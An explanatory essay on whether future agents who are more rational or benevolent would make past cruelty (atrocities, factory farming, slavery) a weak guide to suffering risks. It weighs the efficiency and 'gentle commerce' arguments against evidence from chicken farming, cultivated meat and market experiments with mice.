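# Whether Rational or Benevolent Future Agents Would Make Past Cruelty a Poor Guide to the Future

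## How past cruelty bears on the future, and the objection from better agents

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future event or trend that would cause suffering far beyond anything so far on Earth. The term comes from a small literature, about ten years old, in which philosophers and other researchers ask how people alive today could affect the very long run. A suffering risk is distinguished mainly by its scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk, describes such an outcome as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. A single life in that future might be no worse than a battery hen's life now, but there would be vastly more such lives.

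Most suffering-risk scenarios involve settling other planets or creating huge numbers of artificial minds. The second kind assumes that such minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, Knutsson (2025) treats the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor. Knutsson also counts mixed futures, in which a great many good lives exist alongside a great many terrible ones. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, states that nobody knows how likely suffering risks are.

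### Why people cite the record

Nobody has seen a suffering risk come true, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate how likely one is. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, concedes that the usual evidence-based methods do not straightforwardly apply to scenarios without a comparable precedent. But history can supply smaller cases of the same mechanisms.

Writers on the subject cite factory farming most often. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* says its rise plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Since 1970 people have killed at least ten billion land animals a year for meat, and by 2020 the number had risen to about seventy billion. Industrial technology made this possible while also making most humans richer. A later technology could likewise raise human living standards while multiplying the suffering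 of beings with no say in the matter, on a larger scale.

Deliberate atrocities are a second body of evidence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of dogmatic and violent movements, counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed about 266 million, and the ten worst account for 68% of those deaths. The estimates are rough, and some of the groupings are debatable by the essay's own account, but the deaths are so concentrated that a forecast based only on typical rulers in typical decades would miss most of the killing. Death tolls also leave out the misery of people who survive. In North Korea, the essay's example, the regime has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, while most of the country's 26 million inhabitants live in poverty and fear.

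Cruelty has also been ordinary. According to the research group Forethought, most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid social rank. It attributes these arrangements to prevailing moral beliefs rather than scarcity, and adds that often even the victims did not see them as obviously wrong. If that is right, wealth alone would not have ended them. But the causal claim is sweeping. Slavery also produced goods that people wanted to buy, and the profits may have shaped moral beliefs.

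Vinding, in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, doubts that people can see atrocities coming, and gives the example of Germany in 1900. The country had colonies, widespread antisemitism and harsh policies against Poles, but Vinding suspects that an average citizen would still have given a very low probability to what the state was doing by 1942. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a calm present. But it is a single case, chosen because it ended badly, so it shows that rapid moral decline can happen, not how often it does.

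In all these inferences, past cruelty is evidence about future cruelty only to the extent that the people or systems later in charge share whatever led earlier ones to be cruel. Similarly, a record of fires in thatched towns is good evidence about other thatched towns but poor evidence about brick ones.

### The objection from better agents

Some people think that they will not share it. An agent, in this debate, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of aims: a person, a government, possibly a machine. The objection has two premises:

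1. The agents who hold great power in the future will be rational or benevolent.
2. Rational or benevolent agents would not cause great suffering.

If both are true, powerful future agents will not cause great suffering, and the long list of past atrocities is a list of what a different sort of agent did. The record then deserves an evidential discount, meaning a reduction in how much past cruelty counts as evidence about the future. (This has nothing to do with the discounting that economists apply to benefits that arrive late.)

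Milder forms of this objection appear even among people who worry about suffering risks. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, lists the common grounds for optimism: technology will make it easier to get what people want without suffering, and many people try to do good while few set out to do harm. Baumann considers this only weak evidence and cites the growth of factory farming as evidence against it. The Center on Long-Term Risk grants that most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future around goals other than increasing suffering. But an agent with no desire to cause suffering can still cause a great deal of it while pursuing other goals.

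The second premise can also be tested against history. Some people in the past were rational, and some were kind. Any case in which such a person caused great suffering is direct evidence against the premise. So an objector cannot set the historical record aside without examining it, because it includes evidence about how rational and benevolent agents behave.

The "or" in the premises creates a further difficulty, because three quite different kinds of agent could satisfy them, and each would make the past irrelevant only under its own conditions.

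An instrumentally rational agent chooses effective means to its aims, whatever those aims are. Greater rationality of this sort removes mistakes, so it makes past cruelty irrelevant to the future only if gentler methods would have served the perpetrators' own aims better, or if gentler methods will be more effective from now on. Ben West argued for the second possibility in 2017, in a passage that *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* quotes and disputes. The agent must also not want suffering as an end, because more effective means would then produce more suffering.

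A reflective agent goes further and examines its own aims, revising them in light of argument and information. Past cruelty is irrelevant to how such agents will behave if three conditions hold: cruel people would have dropped their values after careful thought, careful thought leads agents with different starting values to similar and kinder conclusions (which philosophers call moral convergence), and agents act on what they conclude. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that a fanatic might go through an idealised process of reflection and still endorse the values he began with.

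Benevolence, caring about the welfare of others for its own sake, looks like the safest of the three, but much depends on whom the agent cares about and how much. A ruler devoted to the welfare of citizens may do nothing for foreigners or animals. The agent also has to put this care ahead of the other things it wants when they conflict, and to know how its policies affect people. A benevolent agent without power changes little. Vinding recalls the Buddhist monk Shantideva, who wrote in favour of compassion for all sentient beings around the year 700, and Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore, who argued against the exploitation of animals before factory farming existed. Factory farming developed even though their arguments were already available.

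A person can have one of these qualities without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The argument therefore works only if both premises are about the same kind of agent. Someone could defend premise one by pointing out that competition weeds out incompetent rulers, and premise two by pointing out that kind people dislike hurting others. Each defence may be sound, but together they don't establish the conclusion, because the first concerns competence and the second concerns kindness.

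### Means, side effect, aim

Past suffering also came in different kinds, and more rational or kinder agents would affect some kinds more than others.

Instrumental cruelty is suffering that someone inflicts to serve a further aim, such as output or obedience. During the Great Purge of the 1930s, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to fictitious treason, and then executed them. The torture produced confessions but was useless for finding traitors, so whether one calls it irrational depends on which of these one thinks was the aim.

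The suffering in factory farms is incidental, a side effect that nobody wants or uses. Baumann explains that the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products happens to involve miserable conditions, and that the people responsible either do not care or would prefer a painless method but will not pay for it. If a harmless method cost less, it would end this suffering even if nobody's attitudes changed.

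People also want some cruelty for its own sake. Crowds at gladiator fights and public executions came to enjoy the violence, and a more efficient way of reaching some other goal would not have satisfied them in the same way. People can also want wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake, beyond what deterrence requires. In a survey of 1,084 people, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* found that 11 to 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever, and gave matching answers to two related questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the share was 19 to 25%. These figures are a poor guide to what anyone would do with real power, because agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences and the national samples cannot have been large. But they make it hard to maintain that only a few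 sadists desire extreme suffering.

Baumann sorts suffering risks somewhat differently, into incidental, agential (an agent intends the harm) and natural. The incidental class includes experiments on sentient creatures, where the harm can be part of how the experimenter gains knowledge, and the agential class includes threats meant to make an opponent yield. Both can be instrumental cruelty in the sense used here. Natural suffering, such as hunger and disease among wild animals, has no perpetrator, so an argument about what perpetrators were like doesn't apply to it. An institution can also involve more than one kind of suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, slaveholders permitted most of the suffering under slavery because they gave their victims no moral weight, but they intended the suffering caused by corporal punishment.

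*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that, of all past suffering, intended harm should count most in a forecast. Its reasoning is that as technology gives people more control over disease, famine and accident, outcomes will depend more on what powerful agents want for its own sake, and deliberate killing is the best evidence of that. This is plausible for harms that everybody would like to be rid of, but it fits factory farming badly. Control over nature grew enormously in the twentieth century, and incidental suffering among animals grew with it because the people in control did not mind. The essay calls factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of the present time but leaves it out of its table of atrocities, partly for methodological reasons.

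### Efficient for whom

People who expect rational agents to give up cruelty often argue that it is inefficient. Efficiency has two senses, which lead to different forecasts. An activity is privately efficient if the person who controls it gains more from it than they lose, and socially efficient if its gains exceed the losses to everyone, victims included.

A factory farm that makes a profit is privately efficient. Whether it is socially efficient depends on how much the animals' suffering weighs against the benefit of cheap meat. An instrumentally rational owner who cares only about profit will keep the farm going either way. The same distinction applies to the argument over whether slavery paid, because proof that slavery made a whole society poorer would not show that it made slaveholders poorer. Rationality alone moves an agent towards what is privately efficient. Benevolence narrows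 the gap between private and social efficiency, because an agent who cares about the victims is also worse off when they suffer.

Even social efficiency does not exclude cruelty. A practice that torments a few people and slightly benefits millions can be socially efficient if the small benefits add up to more than the harm. Knutsson objects to this kind of sum, holding that larger benefits to others are not enough to justify exposing someone to a risk of extreme suffering without consent. An agent that accepted the sum would be rational and, in its way, benevolent, but could still commit some of the same cruelties as past agents.

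### How much weight the past keeps

A short formula keeps the two premises apart:

W = P × R + (1 − P)

W is the weight past cruelty has as evidence about the future, as a share of the weight it would have if future agents were just like past ones. P is the probability that agents of the better kind will hold decisive power in the future. R is the share of past cruelty that these agents would still cause. It is measured by the amount of suffering rather than the number of episodes, because a few episodes can account for most of the harm.

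The formula is an average over two possibilities. With probability P the better agents are in charge, and then only the part of the record that they would repeat remains relevant, which is R. With probability 1 − P they are not in charge, and the record counts in full. The evidential discount is whatever W leaves over:

1 − W = P × (1 − R)

Premise one is that P is high, and premise two is that R is low. Because the discount is a product, a strong premise cannot make up for a weak one. For example, if rational agents would repeat most of what past agents did, there is almost no discount, even if future agents will almost certainly be highly rational.

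W measures how far the record of past cruelty carries over to the future, not the probability of a suffering risk. It leaves out how much more harm a future agent could do with better tools and far larger populations. It also omits the chance that future agents will be worse than past ones, in which case the record would lead us to underestimate future cruelty.

P and R also depend on how strictly one defines "better". One can make R arbitrarily low by describing an agent so wise, well informed and widely compassionate that it would never do anything cruel. But each added quality makes it less likely that the agents who end up in charge will fit the description, so P falls too. A looser definition, such as competence at reaching one's goals, makes a high P easy to defend but barely constrains R.

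## The claim that efficient technology leaves suffering behind

West (2017) argues in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* that suffering is usually an inefficient way to get things done, so people with better technology will cause less of it even if they care no more about it than people do now. This is one argument for a low R, the share of past cruelty that better agents would repeat. West wrote for a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

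West had expected technology to make the future worse, as it had done with farming. People in the United States kill about ten billion land animals a year for food, roughly thirty per inhabitant, and West thought most of these animals probably had lives not worth living. Over lunch in late 2014, an unnamed acquaintance replied that this suffering was only a side effect of producing cheap food that tasted good.

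### West's argument

Slightly condensed, West's reasoning goes like this:

1. People are generally lazy rather than evil, so they will cause suffering only if it saves them effort.
2. The most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering.
3. As technology improves, people will therefore move towards solutions without suffering.
4. People will also make a small effort to reduce suffering, and technology will make the effort needed smaller.
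5. So the future will contain less net suffering, and it will be good.

West uses "laziness" to mean taking the easiest route to a goal, which is close to what instrumental rationality recommends to anyone who prefers to use less effort.

The main historical support for this claim is the replacement of horses and mules by cars and trucks, which ended a great deal of beating and overwork, although few buyers chose them for the animals' sake. West expects the same to happen with meat, once growing it without a conscious animal takes less effort than raising one. Machines should likewise replace forced labour, because ploughing a field or harvesting cocoa doesn't require a worker who can feel. West suggests that industrialisation had already made slavery unnecessary for creating wealth in much of the United States, though historians dispute how far slavery had become unprofitable.

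West also notes that a few people are vegan, more pay extra for animal products they believe are less inhumane, and some seek out chocolate made without slave labour. But West knows of no large group that pays more for a crueller product. If the average buyer even slightly prefers the kinder product, it only has to be close in price to compete.

Readers of the post questioned both the start and the end of the argument. One objected to step 1, saying that history is full of needless sadism, such as torture for religious reasons. West answered that a desire for power explains these cases better than a desire for suffering. That may be right, but it moves the problem to step 2, because torture that helps someone keep power is useful to that person.

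Step 5 also has a gap, because suffering could decline every year and still level off at a point where the world is bad on balance. West had assumed this wouldn't happen, but raised the possibility in reply to a reader. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, added that a technology that ends suffering by removing consciousness also ends happiness. That is a poor result for someone who hopes for a flourishing future, though it would still avert a suffering risk.

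### Bodily limits and digital minds

Jim Buhler disputes step 2 in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* (2023). Buhler tentatively accepts that efficient methods have involved less suffering up to now, but thinks West has misunderstood why. A new method is more efficient when it overcomes some limit of the old one. A mule gets tired, can pull only so much, and has to eat even on days when it does no work. If mules had had the same bodies but felt nothing, farmers would still have replaced them with tractors. The mules' bodily limits made them inefficient, and their suffering only accompanied those limits, which Buhler calls a lucky coincidence.

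Vasco Grilo, commenting on Buhler's post, thought suffering might limit how bad conditions on factory farms can get. If a farmer keeps making conditions worse, more animals die or become disabled, and eventually these losses outweigh the savings. Buhler replied with the same test. If the animals had no feelings but the same physical needs, the farmer would face exactly the same limit. Grilo agreed. Suffering in animals is good evidence of unmet physical needs, but it is the unmet needs that cost the farmer money.

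Digital minds, which would run on computers, would not have the physical limits that led people to replace mules. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy, 2022) lists some of their advantages over biological minds, including the ability to copy themselves, modify themselves and travel long distances. Buhler adds that someone might also redesign biological creatures to be far more useful than any slave or farm animal so far. Even if these beings could suffer, the search for efficiency would give people no reason to stop using them.

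Buhler's main claim is that nobody has given a good reason to expect efficiency and low suffering to go together in the long run. Buhler goes further in suspecting that suffering might even be useful in some future activities, so that progress would bring more of it.

The mule comparison leaves out a point in West's favor. People who build digital workers may be able to make them without the capacity for pain, which nobody could do with mules. Jacy makes this point about minds that do unpleasant jobs, but adds that it depends on how useful suffering turns out to be. Digital technology could therefore remove the old reason for replacing workers that suffer while making it easier to avoid creating them.

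### The exchange about sorting

West replied to Buhler with the example of quicksort, a standard algorithm for putting a list in order. West was fairly confident that quicksort involves no suffering, and that any algorithm that suffered while sorting a list would be less efficient.

West called quicksort provably the most efficient way to sort, which is a slight overstatement. Any method that sorts n randomly ordered items by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons on average. For 1,000 items that is about 8,530, and quicksort averages about 11,000. Still, an algorithm so near the minimum has little room for steps that do anything other than sort. West did not know whether the same holds for algorithms that learn, plan or deal with other agents, but would have been surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it doesn't.

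Buhler was sympathetic, and took the example to show only that suffering is by default an inefficient way to motivate an algorithm. Suffering might be useful for other reasons, such as in an experiment that needs a subject that can feel. West objected that a few such examples would not make the future bad overall, because that would require most computation to consist of suffering. Buhler answered that the post was meant to remove one reason for optimism, not to show that the future would be bad overall. Whether the future is good would depend on other considerations.

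Suffering risks, however, depend on the total amount of suffering, so a catastrophe would still be possible even if West's argument is right about proportions. If the proportion of minds that suffer fell to a hundredth of what it is now while the number of minds grew ten-thousandfold, a hundred times as many minds would be suffering. A reader made a similar point about space settlement in a comment on West's original post.

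Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described how efficient technology might still involve suffering. If somebody wants to play a historical or fantasy character as realistically as possible, the easiest way to provide convincing company might be to simulate a world in which the other characters are conscious. The player needn't be cruel. Future computers could be so powerful that even a very small fraction of people playing such games would create an astronomical amount of suffering. Mules are a poor guide here because people didn't buy them for their consciousness, whereas consciousness could be what makes a simulated character convincing. West accepted the point and wrote that step 2 becomes less reasonable the more uses suffering has.

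West later became more worried that disvalue (roughly, anything bad for the one who experiences it) could be instrumentally useful, and in a July 2022 comment on Jacy's essay called this the biggest change of mind since the 2017 post. West's example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which might pursue that goal best if the lack of paperclips made it really sad. Buhler doesn't find this example very convincing, and it is hard to reconcile with quicksort, which sorts well without feeling any distress at disorder. West was still defending the quicksort comparison a year later, and so had become less confident in the argument but had not abandoned it.

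### When avoiding harm gets cheaper

Buhler finds two separate claims in West's post. The first is that the most efficient methods involve less suffering, so people will adopt them anyway. The second is that technology reduces the effort of avoiding suffering, so people who care a little will avoid more of it. Buhler rejects the first claim and tentatively accepts the second, but calls the second pretty weak on its own.

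The two claims differ on who will switch to a harmless method. A person chooses the harmless method when its extra cost over the harmful one, c, is less than the most they would pay to avoid the harm, w. If efficient methods involve less suffering, c will fall below zero, and even someone who doesn't care about the harm (w = 0) will switch. If avoiding harm merely gets cheaper, c falls towards zero without reaching it, and the switch happens only among people whose w is positive.

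The version of the claim that survives Buhler's criticism depends on people having some benevolence, and how much they will sacrifice for others can change. CEvans, a commenter on Buhler's post, suggested that technology had widened people's moral concern by easing competition for resources, which let groups care about outsiders without weakening themselves. If so, concern might shrink again wherever competition is fierce. CEvans gave arms races and the early settlement of space as examples.

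Another difficulty, which Buhler does not raise, is that new technology can increase c as well as reduce it, because c is the difference between two costs. If inventors cut the cost of the harmful method faster than the cost of the harmless one, avoiding harm becomes relatively more expensive.

### How chickens became cheap

This happened to chickens in the twentieth century. Farmers once had to let their birds outdoors at least part of the time, because chickens without sunlight develop vitamin D deficiency. Once chemists could synthesise the vitamin, a farmer could keep a flock indoors for life and save on land and labour. Letting birds outside had been necessary to have healthy birds to sell, but now it was an extra expense, so c in the notation above changed from negative to positive.

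Antibiotics had a similar effect on crowding. Disease spreads quickly in a packed shed, which used to limit how many birds a farmer could profitably keep in one. Antibiotics relaxed that limit, so farmers could spread the cost of the building and its staff over more birds. West puts the space per chicken at 67 square inches, about two thirds of a sheet of paper. That figure fits caged laying hens, but farmers usually raise chickens for meat loose on the floor of a crowded shed.

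Breeders have made meat chickens grow much faster. In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same diet. At eight weeks, the older strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one about 4.2. The newer birds also needed roughly half as much feed for each kilogram of growth, which saves producers a lot of money because feed is their largest expense. But growing so fast strains a bird's legs and heart, and many modern meat chickens have trouble walking.

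These changes cast doubt on Buhler's concession that efficient methods have so far involved less suffering. As chickens became cheaper to raise, their lives got worse, often because of the same invention. Redesigned biological creatures also already exist, since the 2005 strain is one. Grilo's limit exists, but a farmer maximising profit stops only when further crowding would cost more in dead and lame birds than it saved, and the birds' lives at that point can be far from tolerable.

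Mules and chickens had different fates because people wanted pulling power from mules, which an engine could supply, but wanted meat from chickens. For most of the century, meat could come only from an animal, so inventors worked on the animal. One of West's readers proposed "greedy" as a better word than "lazy", since it took work to rebuild chicken housing so that each bird had less room. This matters for step 1 because people put sustained effort into the changes that made the chickens' lives worse.

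West can reply that this is only a stage. Chickens are still an inefficient way to make meat, because they use feed to grow bones and feathers, keep warm and move about. In his 1931 essay *Fifty Years Hence*, Winston Churchill made the same point and predicted that people would stop growing a whole chicken to eat the breast or wing (Flynn 2026, *Sunday Edition*). Ninety-five years later, nearly all chicken meat still comes from chickens. The delay does not refute West's argument, which sets no timetable, but a stage that lasts a century can involve a great deal of suffering.

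### Reforms and cultivated meat in 2025 and 2026

Some of the pressure for better conditions comes through law. California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less than a minimum amount of space, even if the farm is in another state. People may vote for a rule like this even if they would not pay extra for higher-welfare eggs in a shop. The premium is similar, but the rule changes conditions for every hen that supplies the state, while one shopper's purchases help a few hens at most.

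The rule has so far held up in court. Triumph Foods, a Missouri company, sued California over it. By July 2026 a federal court had dismissed most of the company's claims, although the case continues (Neeley, 2026, *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*). But a space requirement does not change the fast-growing chickens bred for meat.

Cultivated meat is a more direct test of West's prediction. Producers grow a small sample of animal cells in tanks of nutrients, so no animal has to live on a farm to become the meat. Dutch scientists presented the first cultivated burger in London in 2013, and it cost $330,000, according to VegNews' *You Can Now Order $19 Lab-Grown Korean Fried Chicken Starting This Week*. Singapore allowed sales of cultivated chicken in 2020, and the United States followed in 2023.

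Costs have since fallen a long way. The *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) from the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, records that several companies announced in 2025 that they had cut the cost of the liquid in which the cells grow to 20 cents a litre or less, a drop of over 99% in a few years. Australian restaurants began serving cultivated quail in 2025, and a California grocer sold the first cultivated meat in an American shop, for a limited time.

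In August 2025 the Texas Tribune (2025) quoted Paul Mozdziak, a professor at North Carolina State University, who thought only diners at high-end restaurants would eat cultivated meat. Fifteen months later the Californian company Upside Foods launched a new cultivated chicken in university and company canteens and in eight restaurants, where dishes start at $12. Its chief executive, Uma Valeti, told Ataman (2026), in *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*, that Upside sells the chicken to caterers at about the price of premium organic chicken. The product also contains soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil, which help keep the cost down.

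Upside says it can make more than a million pounds of cultivated chicken a year. Fox (2026), in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production*, notes that this is capacity, not verified output. Even full capacity would replace only roughly 330,000 chickens, assuming about three pounds of meat per bird, or one for every 30,000 land animals that Americans kill in a year.

Premium organic chicken costs much more than ordinary chicken, so c has fallen steeply but is still positive. West's central prediction, that the kinder product will win once it is cheaper, is therefore still untested. Milk sales provide some indirect evidence that buyers will switch. Plant-based products rose from around 6% of American milk sales to 15% in about a decade, according to Fortune (2024), though dairy still has most of the market.

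Cultivated meat may also run short of money before it becomes cheap. Flynn puts investment at over $2.5 billion from 2021 through 2023. According to GFI, companies raised $139 million in 2024 and $73.9 million in 2025. Believer Meats, one of the five companies that had attracted about half of the venture capital by 2023, has since gone out of business. Harvey (2026) reports in *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* that Upside is interested in its factory. In Step 3, the better method arrives with progress, but someone has to fund years of losses first.

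The people who fund and develop cultured meat have mixed motives. The meat companies Tyson and JBS invested, presumably for profit. Valeti describes Upside's purpose as challenging the assumption that eating meat requires killing an animal. One of West's readers argued in 2017 that the search for cultured meat began with people who were troubled by factory farming, not with people looking for a cheaper product. If so, benevolence is partly responsible for what West attributes to laziness.

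Other people are working to keep cultivated meat off the market. West foresaw that campaigners against genetically modified food might oppose it out of a misguided attachment to nature, but the opposition is motivated at least as much by protecting income. Meat producers backed the bans in Florida and Alabama, and Fortune quotes Collins, a supporter of Florida's ban, who named safety as the main reason but also wanted to protect a billion-dollar industry. A method that is efficient for society can still ruin a rancher, who may then be rational to lobby against it. Where a ban is in force, cultivated meat can't replace conventional meat by becoming cheaper.

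At least nine American states have banned cultivated meat or restricted state funding for it. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Florida's ban and ruled that federal inspection law does not override it, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026). Texas has imposed a two-year ban on sales. Upside and Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, have challenged that ban before the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, arguing that it shields the state's cattle industry from outside competition, according to Protein Report's *Ivy Farm wins UK approval for cell-cultured Wagyu pet food* (2026). Texas still permits research, so companies there can keep lowering production costs while sales are banned.

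## The claim that commerce makes people gentler

West's argument depends on better tools. An older argument is that trading more with one another makes people gentler and violence less attractive. Historians call this the doux commerce thesis, from the French for "gentle commerce". By the mid-eighteenth century, most educated Europeans accepted some version of it. If it is right, people who trade more than their ancestors did should also be less cruel, even if they are born no kinder.

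### Montesquieu, Paine and the taming of princes

The French political philosopher Montesquieu made the best-known statement of this claim in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), where he wrote that, almost as a general rule, manners are gentle wherever there is commerce. He argued that trade spreads knowledge of how other nations live, and that people who can compare customs lose some of their prejudices. He also thought that trade naturally leads to peace, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, one needing to buy and the other to sell.

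Montesquieu did not think commerce made people generous. He complained that in countries where people care only about commerce, they charge money for the smallest acts of humanity. He thought traders acquire a sense of "exact justice", which rules out robbery but also discourages sacrificing one's own interests for other people's. He wrote that hospitality is rare in trading countries and common among wandering peoples who live partly by plunder. So the gentleness he had in mind was mostly an absence of violence, which falls well short of benevolence.

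Montesquieu's most detailed example concerns rulers. Medieval English kings extorted money from Jews by torture. King John had one man's teeth pulled, one a day for seven days, until the man paid ten thousand marks of silver to make it stop. Merchants later adopted bills of exchange, written orders to pay that let them move wealth abroad without moving coins. (Montesquieu credits Jewish merchants with inventing them, which historians now regard as a legend.) A prince could not find this wealth to seize it, and harsh rule would drive it abroad. Montesquieu thought people were fortunate that their interests required them to be humane even when their passions tempted them to be wicked.

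The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the standard history of this idea, *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). As Public Books' *B-Sides* recounts, Christian theologians had long condemned avarice as a deadly sin. But after the bloodshed of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, avarice began to look like a useful check on political ambition and religious fanaticism. Those passions had done more damage, whereas greedy people at least weigh the consequences of what they do.

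Eighteenth-century writers seldom explained how commerce was supposed to improve people's character. In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, Hirschman (1982) says the fullest account he could find was in a merchants' handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard says merchants learn to deliberate, be honest and watch what they say, because a scandal would damage their credit. He admits that they may only be keeping up appearances.

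Paine, in *Rights of Man, Part 2* (1792), applied the argument to whole nations. He thought it better to improve people's condition through their own interests than to preach at them. He argued that nations can get foreign goods more cheaply by trade than by war, and that a nation that ruins its customers also ruins itself. England, for example, would destroy its own commerce if it destroyed every other country's. He concluded that trade would end war if governments let it spread as far as it could.

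These writers lived at the height of the Atlantic slave trade. In the chapter after the one about princes, Montesquieu remarks that voyages to Africa became necessary to supply men for the mines and fields of America. Terjanian opens *Commerce and Its Discontents* with a French ode to commerce whose author, Douin, interrupts it halfway through to call the slave trade odious. A slave merchant could be scrupulously honest with his customers, insurers and creditors because he needed their continued business. The Africans in the hold of his ship could not withdraw anything he wanted, whereas a banker mistreated by a prince could send his money to Amsterdam.

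Rulers could also take away a merchant's means of escape. Montesquieu reports that in 1745 the Russian empress expelled the Jews because they were sending abroad the money of people banished to Siberia. Russian subjects could neither leave nor move their property without permission, and Montesquieu thought commerce could not develop properly under such laws. The philosopher Céline Spector concludes from this passage that commerce cannot impose freedom. If so, trade restrains a despot only if the despot has already given up some control.

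### How trade might restrain violence

The thesis combines several mechanisms, and they need different conditions.

The simplest is repeated dealing. A robber gains once, while a trader gains every time the two parties meet. Let L be what robbing someone would bring after costs, g the gain from each round of trade, and δ the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Trade is then worth g/(1 − δ) in total, on average, and robbery is the worse choice when

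g/(1 − δ) > L

Suppose each round of trade brings 10 and robbery would bring 60. Continued trade is worth 100 when δ is 0.9, which makes it better than robbery, but only 50 when δ is 0.8, which makes it worse. So this mechanism works only if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time, which an army passing through a village or a government about to fall does not.

Reputation can protect even people who will meet only once. Ricard's merchant treats a stranger well because future partners may hear about it. But this works only if those partners would hear about mistreatment and object to it. The people who lent money to slave merchants generally knew what the merchants traded in and lent to them anyway.

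The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known modern version in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a book about the long decline of violence. Pinker argues that trade makes other people more valuable alive than dead, because the dead can't buy or sell. Commerce is one of several causes he gives for the decline. Another is a state strong enough to punish robbers, which traders usually need as well.

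This is a good reason not to massacre trading partners, but it doesn't rule out enslaving them, because slaves are also worth more alive than dead. Trade protects a person from enslavement only if they are worth more as a free partner than as a captive. If a captive would produce v a year and cost k to feed and guard, this means g > v − k, where g is now the yearly gain from dealing with them freely. Adam Smith believed that slave labour cost more than it seemed to, which would make this condition easier to meet. Without that extra cost, a captor gains more by taking everything a person produces than by paying for part of it.

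The most important conditions are therefore that potential victims can refuse, by leaving, hiding their property or fighting back, and that they have something to sell that others can't simply take. If they can't refuse, nobody has to offer them terms. Settlers who want a people's land and have no use for their labour or goods lose no trade by killing them or driving them out. Farm animals can't take part in the bargain, since they can neither refuse nor agree to terms.

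Trade may also change habits. People who bargain for a living get used to weighing consequences, holding back anger and working out what others want. The German sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman quotes, thought that competition made sellers study their customers' wishes with an attention otherwise found only in love. Such habits might outlast the incentives behind them and even benefit people who have nothing to sell. But people can attend to others' wishes without sympathizing with them, and those used to weighing consequences can also put a price on captives.

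Repeated dealing, reputation and the value of a trading partner do not change people's aims. They reduce the share of past cruelty that better agents would repeat (R in the earlier formula) only for victims with some bargaining power. Trade would have to change what people care about to reduce it for anyone else.

### The fear that markets use up morals

Many critics have argued that markets wear away the morals that every society needs, including a market society. Hirschman calls this the self-destruction thesis. Conservative opponents of the British government complained in the 1730s that money was dissolving older loyalties, and Marx and Engels made a similar complaint a century later. The economist Fred Hirsch gave the argument its modern form in 1976. Buyers and sellers rely on truthfulness, trust and restraint, which Hirsch thought people had inherited from older and more religious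 societies. But markets encourage everyone to pursue their own advantage, so each generation passes on a little less of these virtues.

The German philosopher Max Horkheimer argued in the 1940s that people had once expected reason to tell them which aims were worth having, but in a society built on self-interest they came to use it only to find the means to whatever they already wanted. If he was right, commerce makes people more instrumentally rational but less reflective about their aims, which is no improvement when those aims are cruel.

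Hirschman's explanation of why the doux commerce thesis went out of fashion also explains some of its earlier appeal. The commercial expansion of previous centuries had often been violent, but most of the violence fell on people in Africa, Asia and America, and the thesis was most popular among people who had escaped it. With the Industrial Revolution, Europeans began to lose their own trades and communities, and their thinkers stopped describing commerce as gentle.

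Economists who liked markets did little to revive the claim that commerce makes people gentler. Their arguments for the efficiency of markets strictly apply to perfect competition, in which large numbers of anonymous buyers and sellers all accept the going price. Hirschman points out that such people never bargain or get to know each other, so they form no ties. More efficient markets may not make people gentler, because the features that make a market efficient can remove the personal contact that was supposed to civilise them.

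Hirschman thought both theses were very probably true at once. A market society can build up trust while also using it up. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger, and for whom.

### Experiments with mice and vaccines

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tried to measure the effect in *Morals and Markets* (2013). They offered students in Germany money to let a healthy young mouse die. The mice were surplus laboratory animals, and everyone first saw a video of how they would be killed. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less.

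Another 72 people traded in pairs. The experimenters entrusted a mouse to the seller, and if the seller and buyer agreed on a price, they divided €20 and the mouse died. According to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013), 72% were willing to make a deal. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76%, and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10. When the choice had no moral side, the setting made little difference.

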